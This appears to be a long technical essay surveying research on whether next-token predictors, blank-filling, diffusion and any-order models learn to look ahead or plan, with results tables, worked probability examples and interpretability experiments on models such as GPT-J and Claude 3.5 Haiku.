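The network can also do its extra computation without outputting any tokens. *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, describes latent lookahead, where a network pauses at selected points and feeds its internal state back in as if it were the next token, several times in a row. Training requires the first of these states to predict the next true token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. The states can also exchange information in both directions, so what the network computes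 about a later token can change its prediction of the next one.

Sudoku illustrates why this could help. Suppose the first empty cell could be 1 or 3, and a later cell in the same row can only be 3. The first cell must then be 1. A network that fills in the cells in order has to account for the later cell before it writes anything. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ProsQA is a set of logical reasoning questions. "Pause tokens" refers to a network that gets extra meaningless tokens before it answers.

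| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The pause tokens add computation but no training to look ahead, so they provide the control that Du and colleagues' experiments with imagined continuations lacked. On the small Sudoku, they account for about half of the improvement. On the large one, they make no difference, while latent lookahead nearly triples accuracy. Neither method helps much in mazes.

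However, pause tokens don't match all of latent lookahead's additional computation. A network can process pause tokens together in a single pass, but it has to compute latent lookahead's states one after another, since each depends on the one before. With ten states, a training step takes eleven passes through the network instead of the usual one. Generating text also takes several passes before a token. The gain on the large Sudoku could therefore come from the repeated passes as well as from the training to predict later tokens.

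## Filling blanks as a reason to look ahead

The commenter who argued in 2019 that looking ahead adds no information made an exception for systems that learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. This kind of training, called masked language modelling, hides some of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. A next-token predictor has to guess the "an" in "She ate an apple" from "She ate" alone. A blank-filling model might be given "She ate ___ apple", where the missing word is almost certainly "an", and at another point in training "She ate an ___". It therefore learns to predict articles from nouns as well as nouns from articles. The best-known model trained this way is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

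The commenter suggested that such a system could use its backward predictions to check its forward ones. If the article and the noun are both hidden, the system could consider each likely noun, predict the article from it, and compare the result with the article it predicts from "She ate" alone. This would be looking ahead, because the system would be computing something about a later token that is still hidden. Reading a visible "apple" to the right of a blank is not looking ahead, any more than reading the history is.

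### Comparing the two directions

Let x and y be neighbouring tokens that can each be 0 or 1, with x first. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities.

| Prediction | Probability if the visible token is 1 | Probability if the visible token is 0 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, predicted from y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 |
| y = 1, predicted from x | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the odds that x is 1 are 4 to 1 if y is 1 and 1 to 4 if y is 0, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. If both rows came from one joint distribution, both odds ratios would equal

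P(1,1) × P(0,0) / (P(1,0) × P(0,1)),

where the first number in each bracket is x. This expression stays the same if we swap x and y, so it can't depend on the direction of prediction. No joint distribution fits both rows, and at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

Comparing the forward and backward predictions doesn't show which one to change. Suppose that 0 and 1 are equally common in both positions, and the model averages the logarithms of the two odds ratios. Both odds ratios become 6, so the 0.8 and the 0.6 both become 0.71. If x and y match in 80 per cent of cases, the average log loss on y falls from 0.85 to 0.75 bits. If they match in 60 per cent of cases, the forward prediction was already right, and the loss on y rises from 0.97 to 1.01 bits.

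The total loss over both directions falls by 0.07 bits in either case, so a blank-filling model would gain from this compromise because it is scored in both directions during training. A system scored only on forward predictions would gain only if its backward predictions helped improve its forward ones.

As the no-information argument implies, the check would add nothing if all four probabilities were exact, because the two odds ratios would then agree. The ratios can also agree when the predictions are wrong. For example, a model that uses 0.6 in both directions passes the check even if the correct value is 0.8.

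*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains that a plain next-token predictor gives each text only one probability, so there is nothing to compare it with. The three numbers it needs in the example are the probability that x is 1 and the probability that y is 1 for each value of x. These fix the probabilities of all four texts, and any three numbers between 0 and 1 will do, so even an untrained next-token predictor is consistent. The blank-filling model in the table has four numbers, which must satisfy one constraint to be consistent. For a text of L tokens with V possible tokens, a joint distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers, while a model that fills in single blanks has L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), which is nearly ten times as many for texts of ten tokens with a large vocabulary.

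A blank-filling model's extra probabilities don't have to conflict. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives the example of a model that computes all its probabilities from one table of counts of short word sequences. Its predictions therefore agree, although they may fit new text poorly. A neural network has no such table, and ordinary blank-filling training doesn't compare its predictions with one another.

### Inconsistencies in trained models

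Young and colleagues applied the odds-ratio test to RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. In the sentence "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", for example, they considered "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Predicting either word from the other gives eight probabilities, and if these are consistent, any seven determine the eighth. Across 7,431 such sets, RoBERTa's probability typically differed from the one calculated from the other seven by a factor of more than two. The calculated probability was sometimes above 1. Young and colleagues call their way of choosing word pairs somewhat unprincipled, so the exact size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

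Young and colleagues also tested two larger models from Google, T5 and UL2, which can fill a blank with several words. These models handle the text with blanks separately from the words that fill them. The researchers hid different parts of a question and supplied the missing words separately, so the model always had the same text. On multiple-choice questions, two ways of dividing the same question led UL2 to favour different answers 14 per cent of the time on average.

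The researchers combined up to ten predictions for each question by choosing the answer that received the highest probability in any of them. This improved accuracy on three sets of questions, and using more predictions tended to help more. So the models' separate predictions contained useful information that a single prediction missed. However, taking the highest probability doesn't make the predictions consistent, and combining several noisy estimates often helps even if nobody checks them for contradictions. A program outside the network did the combining, so the experiment suggests that a network could gain from comparing its own predictions, but not that any network has learned to do so.

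### Blank-filling as a way to discourage lookahead

The 2020 essay on GPT-3 recommended blank-filling for the opposite reason. Its author worried that a network that learned to search through continuations might use that ability to plan in other situations, and wanted a training task with less incentive for search. In the essay's poem, a next-token predictor has to choose between "orange" and "marigold" before it reaches the line that must rhyme. If training hides only that word, the input includes the next line, which ends in "old", so the model can use the rhyme without imagining any continuations.

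The author expected some incentive to remain, for example when the hidden tokens are the moves of strong chess players. The author also preferred blank-filling because it might be better for writing, since the model could revise its text. In a reply to a comment, the author gave the example of a model that describes an aircraft's engine and then its wings. A next-token predictor that doesn't look ahead can only fit the wings to the engine, whereas a model that edits can adjust both until they suit each other. The author acknowledged that search outside the network could still turn up harmful plans, but thought developers could control such a search more easily.

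A commenter who worked on language models replied to the essay that the two training tasks differ only in which tokens they hide. One hides scattered words and the other hides everything after a certain point, and developers can mix the two in any proportion. The commenter suspected that a model writes better the more often its training hides all the later text. If so, developers who want a blank-filling model to write well will bring back much of the incentive that blank-filling was meant to remove.

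The two proposals concern different kinds of blanks. A single blank in visible text gives a model little reason to look ahead, but neighbouring blanks make blank-filling partly a lookahead objective. In "I bought ___ ___", the model has to predict the noun without seeing the article, so its loss double-counts the information the two words share, just as it does for a network that predicts two tokens at once.

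### Training in every order

The chain rule works for any order of the tokens, and a text of D tokens has D! possible orders (120 for five tokens). Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) that a network trained in one order may do badly in another. A known case is the reversal curse. If the training text always says "Paris is the capital of France", a network may be able to name the country from the city but not the city from the country.

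Their remedy is any-order training, which hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and trains the network to predict the hidden ones. Averaged over many examples, this is equivalent to training on all orders. They compared it with next-token training on several tests, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Next-token training | Any-order training |
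|---|---|---|
| Made-up pairs, second item from first | 100 | 100 |
| Made-up pairs, first item from second | 0 | 100 |
| Made-up biographies, birth date from name | 100 | 100 |
| Made-up biographies, name from birth date | 0 | 68 |
| Wikipedia facts, in the order of the text | 14 | 11 |
| Wikipedia facts, in the opposite order | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Path-star task with two arms | 50 | 100 |

Adding reversed copies of the text to next-token training didn't help with the made-up pairs, the biographies or the path-star task. Reversing a text token by token scrambles names of several tokens. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens also failed, with accuracies of 21 and 22 per cent on the made-up pairs. Hiding only 15 per cent of the tokens, for example, rarely hides a whole name, so the network can usually guess the missing part from the rest.

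Most of these tests measure recall, not lookahead. They matter for the consistency check because a network can use its backward predictions only if it has learned to make them. In principle, we could get backward predictions from a next-token predictor by scoring every name together with the birth date and applying Bayes' rule. With the 10,000 fictional people in the test, one question would take 10,000 evaluations.

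The path-star result bears more directly on lookahead. Kitouni and colleagues think any-order training encourages planning because the network learns to predict tokens far ahead and far back. This training also provides the shorter problems that Frydenlund considered essential. For example, if training hides only the 8 in the path 3, 8, 1, 6, 4, the network can find it with one lookup from the 1. The network's architecture probably doesn't explain the result, because Kitouni and colleagues found similar results when they used the same one for every kind of training.

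Any-order training is also harder. On the biographies, backward accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100 per cent. Kitouni and colleagues point out that predicting one token ahead is far easier than predicting the last word of a novel from a little context, and suggest moving gradually from easy predictions to hard ones during training.

### Writing towards a visible ending

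Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, so developers train many code models to fill in the middle. They split each file into a beginning, a middle and an end, move the middle to the last position, and apply ordinary next-token training with teacher forcing. When the model writes the middle, the end of the file is already part of its history. It still has to write code that joins with that ending, and it may have to judge how much is left to write.

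Ding, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction*, argue that next-token training doesn't teach models to look ahead well when they fill a blank in code. They give the example of a model that writes a necessary function call too early and then can't connect its code to the rest of the file. In 5.5 to 9.9 per cent of problems, depending on the model, the generated code failed its tests and contained the correct last line, but not at the end.

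Under a second training objective, the network predicts at each token of the middle what share of the middle is still to come. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on SAFIM, a test of filling in code. For the last column, a program cut the ordinary model's output to fit the type of code that was missing.

| Model | Ordinary training | With length prediction | Ordinary training, output cut to fit |
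|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.7 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 53.4 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.5 | 57.9 | 59.7 |

Length prediction doesn't change the order of the tokens. It adds less than 0.01 per cent to the parameters during training and no computation when the model generates text, so the gain comes from training the network to look ahead. But the network may mainly have learned when to stop, since cutting the ordinary model's output helped even more. On a test of predicting a program's output, where stopping at the right place matters less, the gains were at most 0.8 percentage points.

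Ding and colleagues also used linear regression to estimate the remaining share of the middle from the networks' internal states. The R² was between 0.36 and 0.52 after ordinary training and above 0.91 after training with length prediction. They conclude that next-token training alone doesn't make a network aware of how much is left. But the lower figures are well above zero, so the ordinary networks did represent something related to it. That could be anticipation or just a reflection of how much the model had already written. The higher figures show that the networks learned length prediction, which trained them to make this estimate in the same linear form.

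### Diffusion models on planning puzzles

A masked diffusion model writes by filling in blanks. It starts with every position hidden, predicts all the hidden tokens, keeps one or a few of them, and repeats until the text is complete. Kitouni and colleagues note that any-order training is a way to train such a model. By early 2026, developers had built diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

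Small diffusion models have done much better than next-token predictors on puzzles. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Autoregression* that their diffusion model solved 91.5 per cent of Countdown problems and every Sudoku, while a next-token predictor solved 45.8 per cent of the Countdown problems and 20.7 per cent of the Sudokus. This could be because diffusion models learn to look ahead, because they can start with the easiest blank, or because they do more computation.

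Ye and colleagues designed a path-finding task in which writing the path backwards isn't enough. Each graph has one false branch, and the network may have to look up to five nodes ahead to avoid it. With 50,000 training examples, next-token predictors did well only when they had to look at most one node ahead, and barely beat guessing otherwise. Networks that wrote the path backwards did well only on graphs where writing it forwards requires looking furthest ahead. The diffusion model was always right. Larger next-token predictors, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, still failed, although a Llama model with 7 billion parameters succeeded.

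They then measured the diffusion model's loss on a node that requires looking three nodes ahead, with all the later nodes hidden. A next-token predictor has to make the same prediction, so the diffusion model couldn't benefit from filling in an easier blank first. Its loss was still lower than the next-token predictor's. Ye and colleagues explain that the diffusion model had also learned to predict the node with some of the later ones visible, which is easier. The result is good evidence that blank-filling can teach a network to look ahead, though only for one kind of prediction in a network with about 6 million parameters.

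A model that can choose the order in which it fills blanks may not need to look far ahead. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models solve the path-star task by starting at the end point and filling in the path backwards, with one lookup at each step. As the graphs grew, next-token predictors needed far more training examples than diffusion models did. The two kinds of model needed about the same number when both had to write the path backwards, and also when both had to predict only the first node after the centre.

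Trainin and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the order in which the model fills in nodes. But a model that predicts only the first node can neither fill in later nodes first nor learn from easier blanks elsewhere in the path, so the experiment doesn't rule out the benefit that Ye and colleagues found. Trainin and colleagues also tried graphs that branch at both ends, where the diffusion model started in the middle and worked outwards. A diffusion model may handle graphs like those of Ye and colleagues in the same way.

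The order in which cells are filled also matters in Sudoku. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists a next-token predictor that solved 9.73 per cent of easy puzzles without a learned order and 87.18 per cent with one. On hard puzzles, the version with the learned order solved 32.57 per cent, while a smaller model that combines two kinds of diffusion solved 70.73 per cent.

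In an ordinary diffusion model, the network's computation about one blank can use its computation about the others, even though it will discard most of its predictions for them. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a second model in which the blanks couldn't exchange information, but kept the same rule for choosing the order in which to fill them.

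| Puzzle | Blanks exchange information | Blanks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 96.9% | 71.5% |

The model predicts a token better if it also works on tokens it isn't about to write. That fits the definition of looking ahead, and it resembles the check the commenter proposed in 2019, although nobody has shown that the network compares predictions and corrects contradictions. The independent model also processed only about half as many tokens, so some of the difference could come from computation. He and colleagues then trained next-token predictors to predict several tokens at once. These models still wrote from left to right, but they closed much of the gap and often beat diffusion models that filled in blanks in random order, so much of the gain doesn't require a free choice of order.

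Few of these comparisons give both models the same amount of computation. In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), the best diffusion model solved 83 per cent of hard Sudokus and a next-token predictor solved 1 per cent. The diffusion model ran its network 181 times for each puzzle, though a Sudoku has only 81 cells, and each run can revise its predictions for the whole grid. Part of its advantage may come from these repeated passes.

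The advantage of diffusion is less clear in models trained on general text. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) compared a diffusion model with a next-token predictor on Countdown. Both solved 19.1 per cent of the problems on their own and 31.2 per cent when given a written plan first. On school mathematics problems, a plan helped the diffusion model about twice as much as it helped the next-token predictor. The paper's explanation is that a next-token predictor already builds a coherent answer step by step, while a diffusion model works on all positions at once and benefits more from a fixed outline.

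A free choice of order can even be a disadvantage. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared diffusion models that chose their own order with the same models restricted to left-to-right order. The two did about equally well with one attempt per problem. With many attempts, the restricted models were more likely to find a correct answer at least once, and they could solve most of the problems that the unrestricted models could. Filling in the end first removes the hard decision in the path-star task, but the steps of a written solution usually depend on earlier steps, so starting at the end may help less.

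## Whether training makes earlier computation serve later tokens

Next-token training scores each prediction separately, but in a transformer, the error in one prediction also trains the computation at earlier positions. To predict a token, the transformer uses attention to read internal states it computed at those positions. If different states would have led to a better prediction, training adjusts the computation that produced them. Training can therefore reinforce computation that doesn't help the prediction at its own position but helps a later one, even without an extra objective such as multi-token prediction.

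*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is almost certainly "is", which a network can predict without knowing where the tower stands, but the location may matter a few words later. The post cites research in which language models recalled facts about a noun as soon as it appeared, before they needed them.

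### How a later loss reaches earlier computation

Write ℓ_j for the log loss on the prediction made at position j, and imagine that the network has a separate copy of its parameters for each position, θ_1 to θ_n. The gradient measures how small changes in the parameters would change the loss, and training uses it to lower the loss. The gradient of the total loss is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j = i change the computation at position i to improve the prediction there, and the terms with j > i change it to improve later predictions. There are no terms with j < i, because no position can read the states of a later one. A real transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training adds all these terms together.

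With 64 predictions, there are 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second. The second kind don't necessarily have the larger sum, since many of them may be tiny. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared the two sums over the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, and found that the sum of the terms for the immediate prediction was consistently larger.

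### A model with three parts

A commenter on the 2023 post used a simpler model to show which parts of a network serve later predictions. Each training example has an input x and two targets to predict, z1 and then z2. A shared part, f, turns x into an internal summary y. A second part, g1, predicts z1 from y, and a third, g2, predicts z2 from y and the true z1. Sharing f saves work because both predictions presumably require interpreting x.

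| Part | Does the loss on z1 train it? | Does the loss on z2 train it? |
|---|---|---|
| f | yes | yes |
| g1 | yes | no |
| g2 | no | yes |

Only f has to serve both predictions. In a transformer, f corresponds most closely to the computation in the lower layers, whose results later positions can read, and g1 to the last step before the prediction, whose output no later position reads.

The commenter illustrates what g1 will not learn with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Suppose x is 10, z1 is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z2 is the eleventh, 89. If g2 is too small to work out 89 by itself, g1 will not learn to help by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. One reason is that g2 receives the true 55, not g1's answer. Even if g2 received g1's answer, g1 would not learn to add the decimals, because the loss on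 z2 doesn't train g1 and the loss on z1 penalizes them.

The two predictions compete for f only if f has limited capacity. Suppose that x contains two random bits, a and b, and that z1 equals a with probability 0.9 while z2 always equals b.

| What f passes on | Loss on z1 | Loss on z2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 1.47 bits |
| b only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| both | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

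If y has room for only one bit, the total loss is lowest when f passes on b, which makes the prediction of z1 worse. If y has room for both bits, neither prediction has to suffer. The post claimed that a language model will sacrifice some accuracy on the next token to predict later ones better. When a reader asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity, the commenter replied that the sacrifice was entirely due to capacity constraints.

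By the same reasoning, the post also predicts that networks do most of their preparation for later tokens at positions where the next token is easy, because preparing there does little harm to the prediction of that token.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons earlier states might be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that doesn't help the prediction there but helps a later one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be the ones later positions need. For example, a network might recall the Eiffel Tower's location because some texts continue with "in Paris", and the information would still be available several words later.

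To separate the two, they trained networks without the terms that reward pre-caching. In this myopic training, later positions still use earlier states, but training treats those states as fixed, so a later loss can change how the later position uses them but not how the network computes them. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, called the myopia gap, estimates how much pre-caching improves prediction for a given network and kind of text.

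### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues first designed a task where pre-caching should help. The network reads 64 random numbers, each with a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is the current number x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help with the current output, but it may help with the next ten.

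An ordinary two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position and add up the stored results later. Training doesn't reward a myopic one for computing the sine early, so it would have to read ten raw numbers and process them all in its second layer. The table gives the Huber loss divided by p. Huber loss resembles squared error but penalizes large errors less. If the switch is always on, a network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

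| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% of the time | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% of the time | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Always | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues used linear regression to recover the sine of the current number from the ordinary network's first layer. This worked even when p was 0.01, which leaves about a 90 per cent chance that a given sine isn't needed for any of the next ten outputs. So training can favour computing values in advance even when they usually turn out not to be needed.

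The network here only processes a number it has already read, computing a result that a later position may need. It can't represent the coming numbers in advance because they are random. Evidence of pre-caching is therefore not in itself evidence that a network represents likely future text.

They also trained transformers with GPT-2's smallest architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. The table gives the percentage of products that each network got completely right.

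| Digits in the first and second number | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 100 | 70 |
| 7 and 4 | 96 | 60 |
| 4 and 8 | 99 | 26 |

Both networks failed almost completely on the longest problems. In a second version, Wu and colleagues used numbers of at most five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. With the extra zeros, the ordinary network improved and solved 99 per cent of the problems with two five-digit numbers, while the myopic network's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39 to 5 per cent. This fits pre-caching, because predicting another zero doesn't train a myopic network to work on the product.

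### Smaller effects in ordinary text

On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's smallest architecture (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The losses below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Network | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

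Reading earlier positions lowers the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 nats compared with the network that sees only the current token. The myopic network, which isn't trained to prepare for later positions, achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94 per cent. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to be nearly enough for a network of this size on such short passages.

A small myopia gap could still hide a large trade-off, if an ordinary network gave up a lot of accuracy at each position and gained slightly more at later ones. Wu and colleagues checked this by training another network that read its earlier states from the finished ordinary network. Because this network didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens, it could use its whole capacity for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary network's, so the ordinary network seems to give up very little accuracy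 on the current prediction. The trade-off was also visible along the text, where the myopic network did better than the ordinary one at the first few positions and then fell behind.

Pre-caching matters more in larger models. Wu and colleagues took eight pretrained Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further on 10 million passages, once ordinarily and once myopically. The gap in loss between the two versions increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

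The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because all the models had ordinary training before the myopic training. Some of their pre-caching may have survived the myopic training, which would make the gaps too small. But the myopic training may also have disrupted a network that relied on pre-caching, and a network trained myopically from the start might have found other methods. Passages of 64 tokens also give the models little opportunity to benefit from preparation.

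The 2023 post describes informal experiments that showed the same trend. Its author and colleagues trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each type. The smallest myopic network performed only slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart, and the gap grew with size. The author gives no figures and warns readers not to treat this as strong evidence.

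### Features that appear without preparation

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify another reason a network may compute features that don't help its next prediction. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns for use at some positions will also appear at others, which they call circuit sharing. This can also happen under myopic training, which complicates a suggestion by Wu and colleagues that myopic networks might be easier to interpret because everything they compute serves the next prediction.

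Rofin and colleagues studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In a given position, the colour of some squares doesn't affect which moves are legal next. The network still represented these squares, though less accurately than the relevant ones. The researchers repeated the training and estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing the irrelevant squares. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed, and sharing probably contributed more (the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching and 2.9 to 9.9 for sharing).

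Circuit sharing can't replace pre-caching when a feature never helps predict the next token at any position. In another task, the network reads ten random letters and then has to predict letters drawn from those that most often followed "A". Recording at each random letter whether the previous one was "A" helps with these later predictions, but never with predicting the next random letter. Two-layer networks couldn't learn the task with myopic training.

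Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger myopia gap on text than Wu and colleagues did. Four-layer networks trained on simple children's stories reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. A gap of 0.76 in such small networks seems to conflict with the trend Wu and colleagues found. However, Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients at a later stage, so a loss could no longer change how the network extracts information from earlier states. Part of their gap may therefore arise because the myopic networks read earlier states less well, not because they prepare less for later tokens. Grammatical features such as parts of speech were about equally easy to recover from both kinds of network, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

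Finally, Rofin and colleagues examined Google's pretrained Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They switched off one internal feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. Features with an unusually high or low ratio were more often related to code, mathematics or the structure of text. They also trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the model's internal states, and it relied less on features with a high ratio. They take this as strong evidence that the ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs. It also fits the sine task, where the stored result was not a forecast. But the ratio describes only the finished model, and a feature may have developed for other reasons earlier in training.

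### Giving the two jobs separate positions

If preparation and prediction compete for capacity, separating them should lower the loss. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting an extra token after every token of text. The network makes its prediction at the extra position, and only positions shortly afterward can read the states there. The states at the original positions remain readable, but the network makes no predictions directly from them.

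This design also gives the network an extra step of computation. As a control, Monea and colleagues trained networks that have the same extra step but use the extra position for both jobs. They trained each network on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives the log loss in nats.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Extra step, jobs combined | Extra step, jobs separate |
|---|---|---|---|
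| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separate design beat the ordinary transformer at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.042 to 0.068 nats as the networks got larger. Monea and colleagues expect this growth to continue in larger networks. Judging by the control, however, the growth came from the extra step, since the benefit of separating the jobs stayed at about 0.02 nats throughout. Most of these results come from one training run each, but the benefit of separation held when they trained the 131-million-parameter networks three times on half as much text.

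Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones do seem to compete somewhat, but this reduces next-token accuracy only slightly in networks of this size. Larger networks may prepare more, as the Pythia results suggest, without losing much more next-token accuracy, because they also have more capacity.

### Why preparation doesn't distort the stated probability

Preparing for later tokens can reduce accuracy on the current token, as steering can, but it changes what the network computes, not what it has reason to output. In the two-bit example, if f passes on only b, then g1 gives each value of z1 a probability of 0.5. Knowing a would allow a much better prediction, but g1 receives no information about a, so 0.5 is the best it can do.

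If g1 gave one of the values a higher probability, its average loss on z1 would rise, and the loss on z2 would stay the same because g2 receives the true z1 regardless.

The same is true of a transformer under teacher forcing, since later positions don't take the probabilities it outputs at earlier ones as input. Training can lead it to use less computation for a prediction, but doesn't favor outputting a worse probability than it could give with the information it has computed. A network may still miss the best available probability because its last layer uses the same parameters at every position, but that is another limit on capacity. The 2023 post draws the same distinction, and calls training on fixed text "consequence-blind" because the text doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

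For f, this depends on g2 receiving the true z1 during training. The commenter noted that if g2 received g1's answer instead, the loss on z2 could train f to produce summaries that make g1's answers useful to g2.

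## What experiments find inside trained predictors

Researchers have looked inside trained language models for representations of later tokens, and their results seem to conflict. One group reports planning in all 23 models it tested. Another finds that only one of the large models it compared stores a rhyme at the end of a line and then uses it. Much of the disagreement comes from how much evidence each group requires before calling something planning.

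### Three levels of evidence

Suppose a model has read "She ate", and we want to know whether it already represents "apple". Evidence for this comes at three levels:

- We can predict "apple" from the model's internal states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small extra model that they train to predict something from those states.
- Changing the representation changes what the model writes, including the words before the noun. If we replace "apple" with "pear" inside the network, it should write "a pear" and not "an pear".
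- The network represents several possible nouns, works out something about each, and uses the comparison to choose.

The first two levels concern anticipation, and only the third is evidence of search.

The first level is weak by itself because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe may also compute the prediction itself. For example, a line of verse ending in "fright" is often followed by one ending in "night", so a probe could learn to predict "night" from a state that represents only "fright".

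An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows how large the gap between the first two levels can be. Models were given the first sentence of a children's story and asked to write one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer.

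The researchers then replaced all the states at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the other prompt's animal appeared in less than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The model could still read the earlier positions, so it may have stored the choice there as well, or chosen the animal only when it reached that word. The sentences also did little to prepare for the animal, since many others would fit just as well in a phrase like "a small, curious fox".

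### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-J

An early, informal test of GPT-3 looked only at its output. The prompts described an animal and stopped before the article. GPT-3 favoured "a" when the animal was a tiger and "an" when it was an orangutan, which suggests that the upcoming noun affected the article. But the two descriptions used different words, and the tester acknowledged that a phrase such as "colored orange" might favour "a" without any representation of a tiger. A better pair of prompts would differ only in one arbitrary token at the start, which would determine the kind of noun that comes last.

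In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took its internal state at a single position and tried to recover the tokens it would write next. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, they tried to recover "York" and "City" as well as "New".

Future Lens used several methods to predict GPT-J's later tokens from a single hidden state. One was a linear map from the state to the later output. Another transplanted the state into an unrelated prompt and checked what the model predicted there. The prompt was either a fixed phrase, such as a request to say more about something, or one trained to bring out the information. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method, at its best layer, recovered the token GPT-J itself chose.

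| Method | Two tokens ahead | Three tokens ahead | Four tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The transplants seem to work about as well four tokens ahead as two, but in those experiments the model also read the tokens in between. When it predicted "City", for example, it had both the transplanted state and the words "New York". The trained prompt was still more than twice as accurate as a baseline that used only pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the state did add information. The linear map used only the state, and its accuracy nearly halved between two and four tokens ahead.

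Pal and colleagues also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. In a phrase like "New York City", representing the later words may just mean recognising a familiar name. The experiment shows that a state can contain information about later tokens, but not that this information affects the choice of earlier tokens.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

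Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided evidence at the second level in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a separate network, called a transcoder, to break the model's internal computation into features. Each feature ideally stands for a single concept, such as a particular word.

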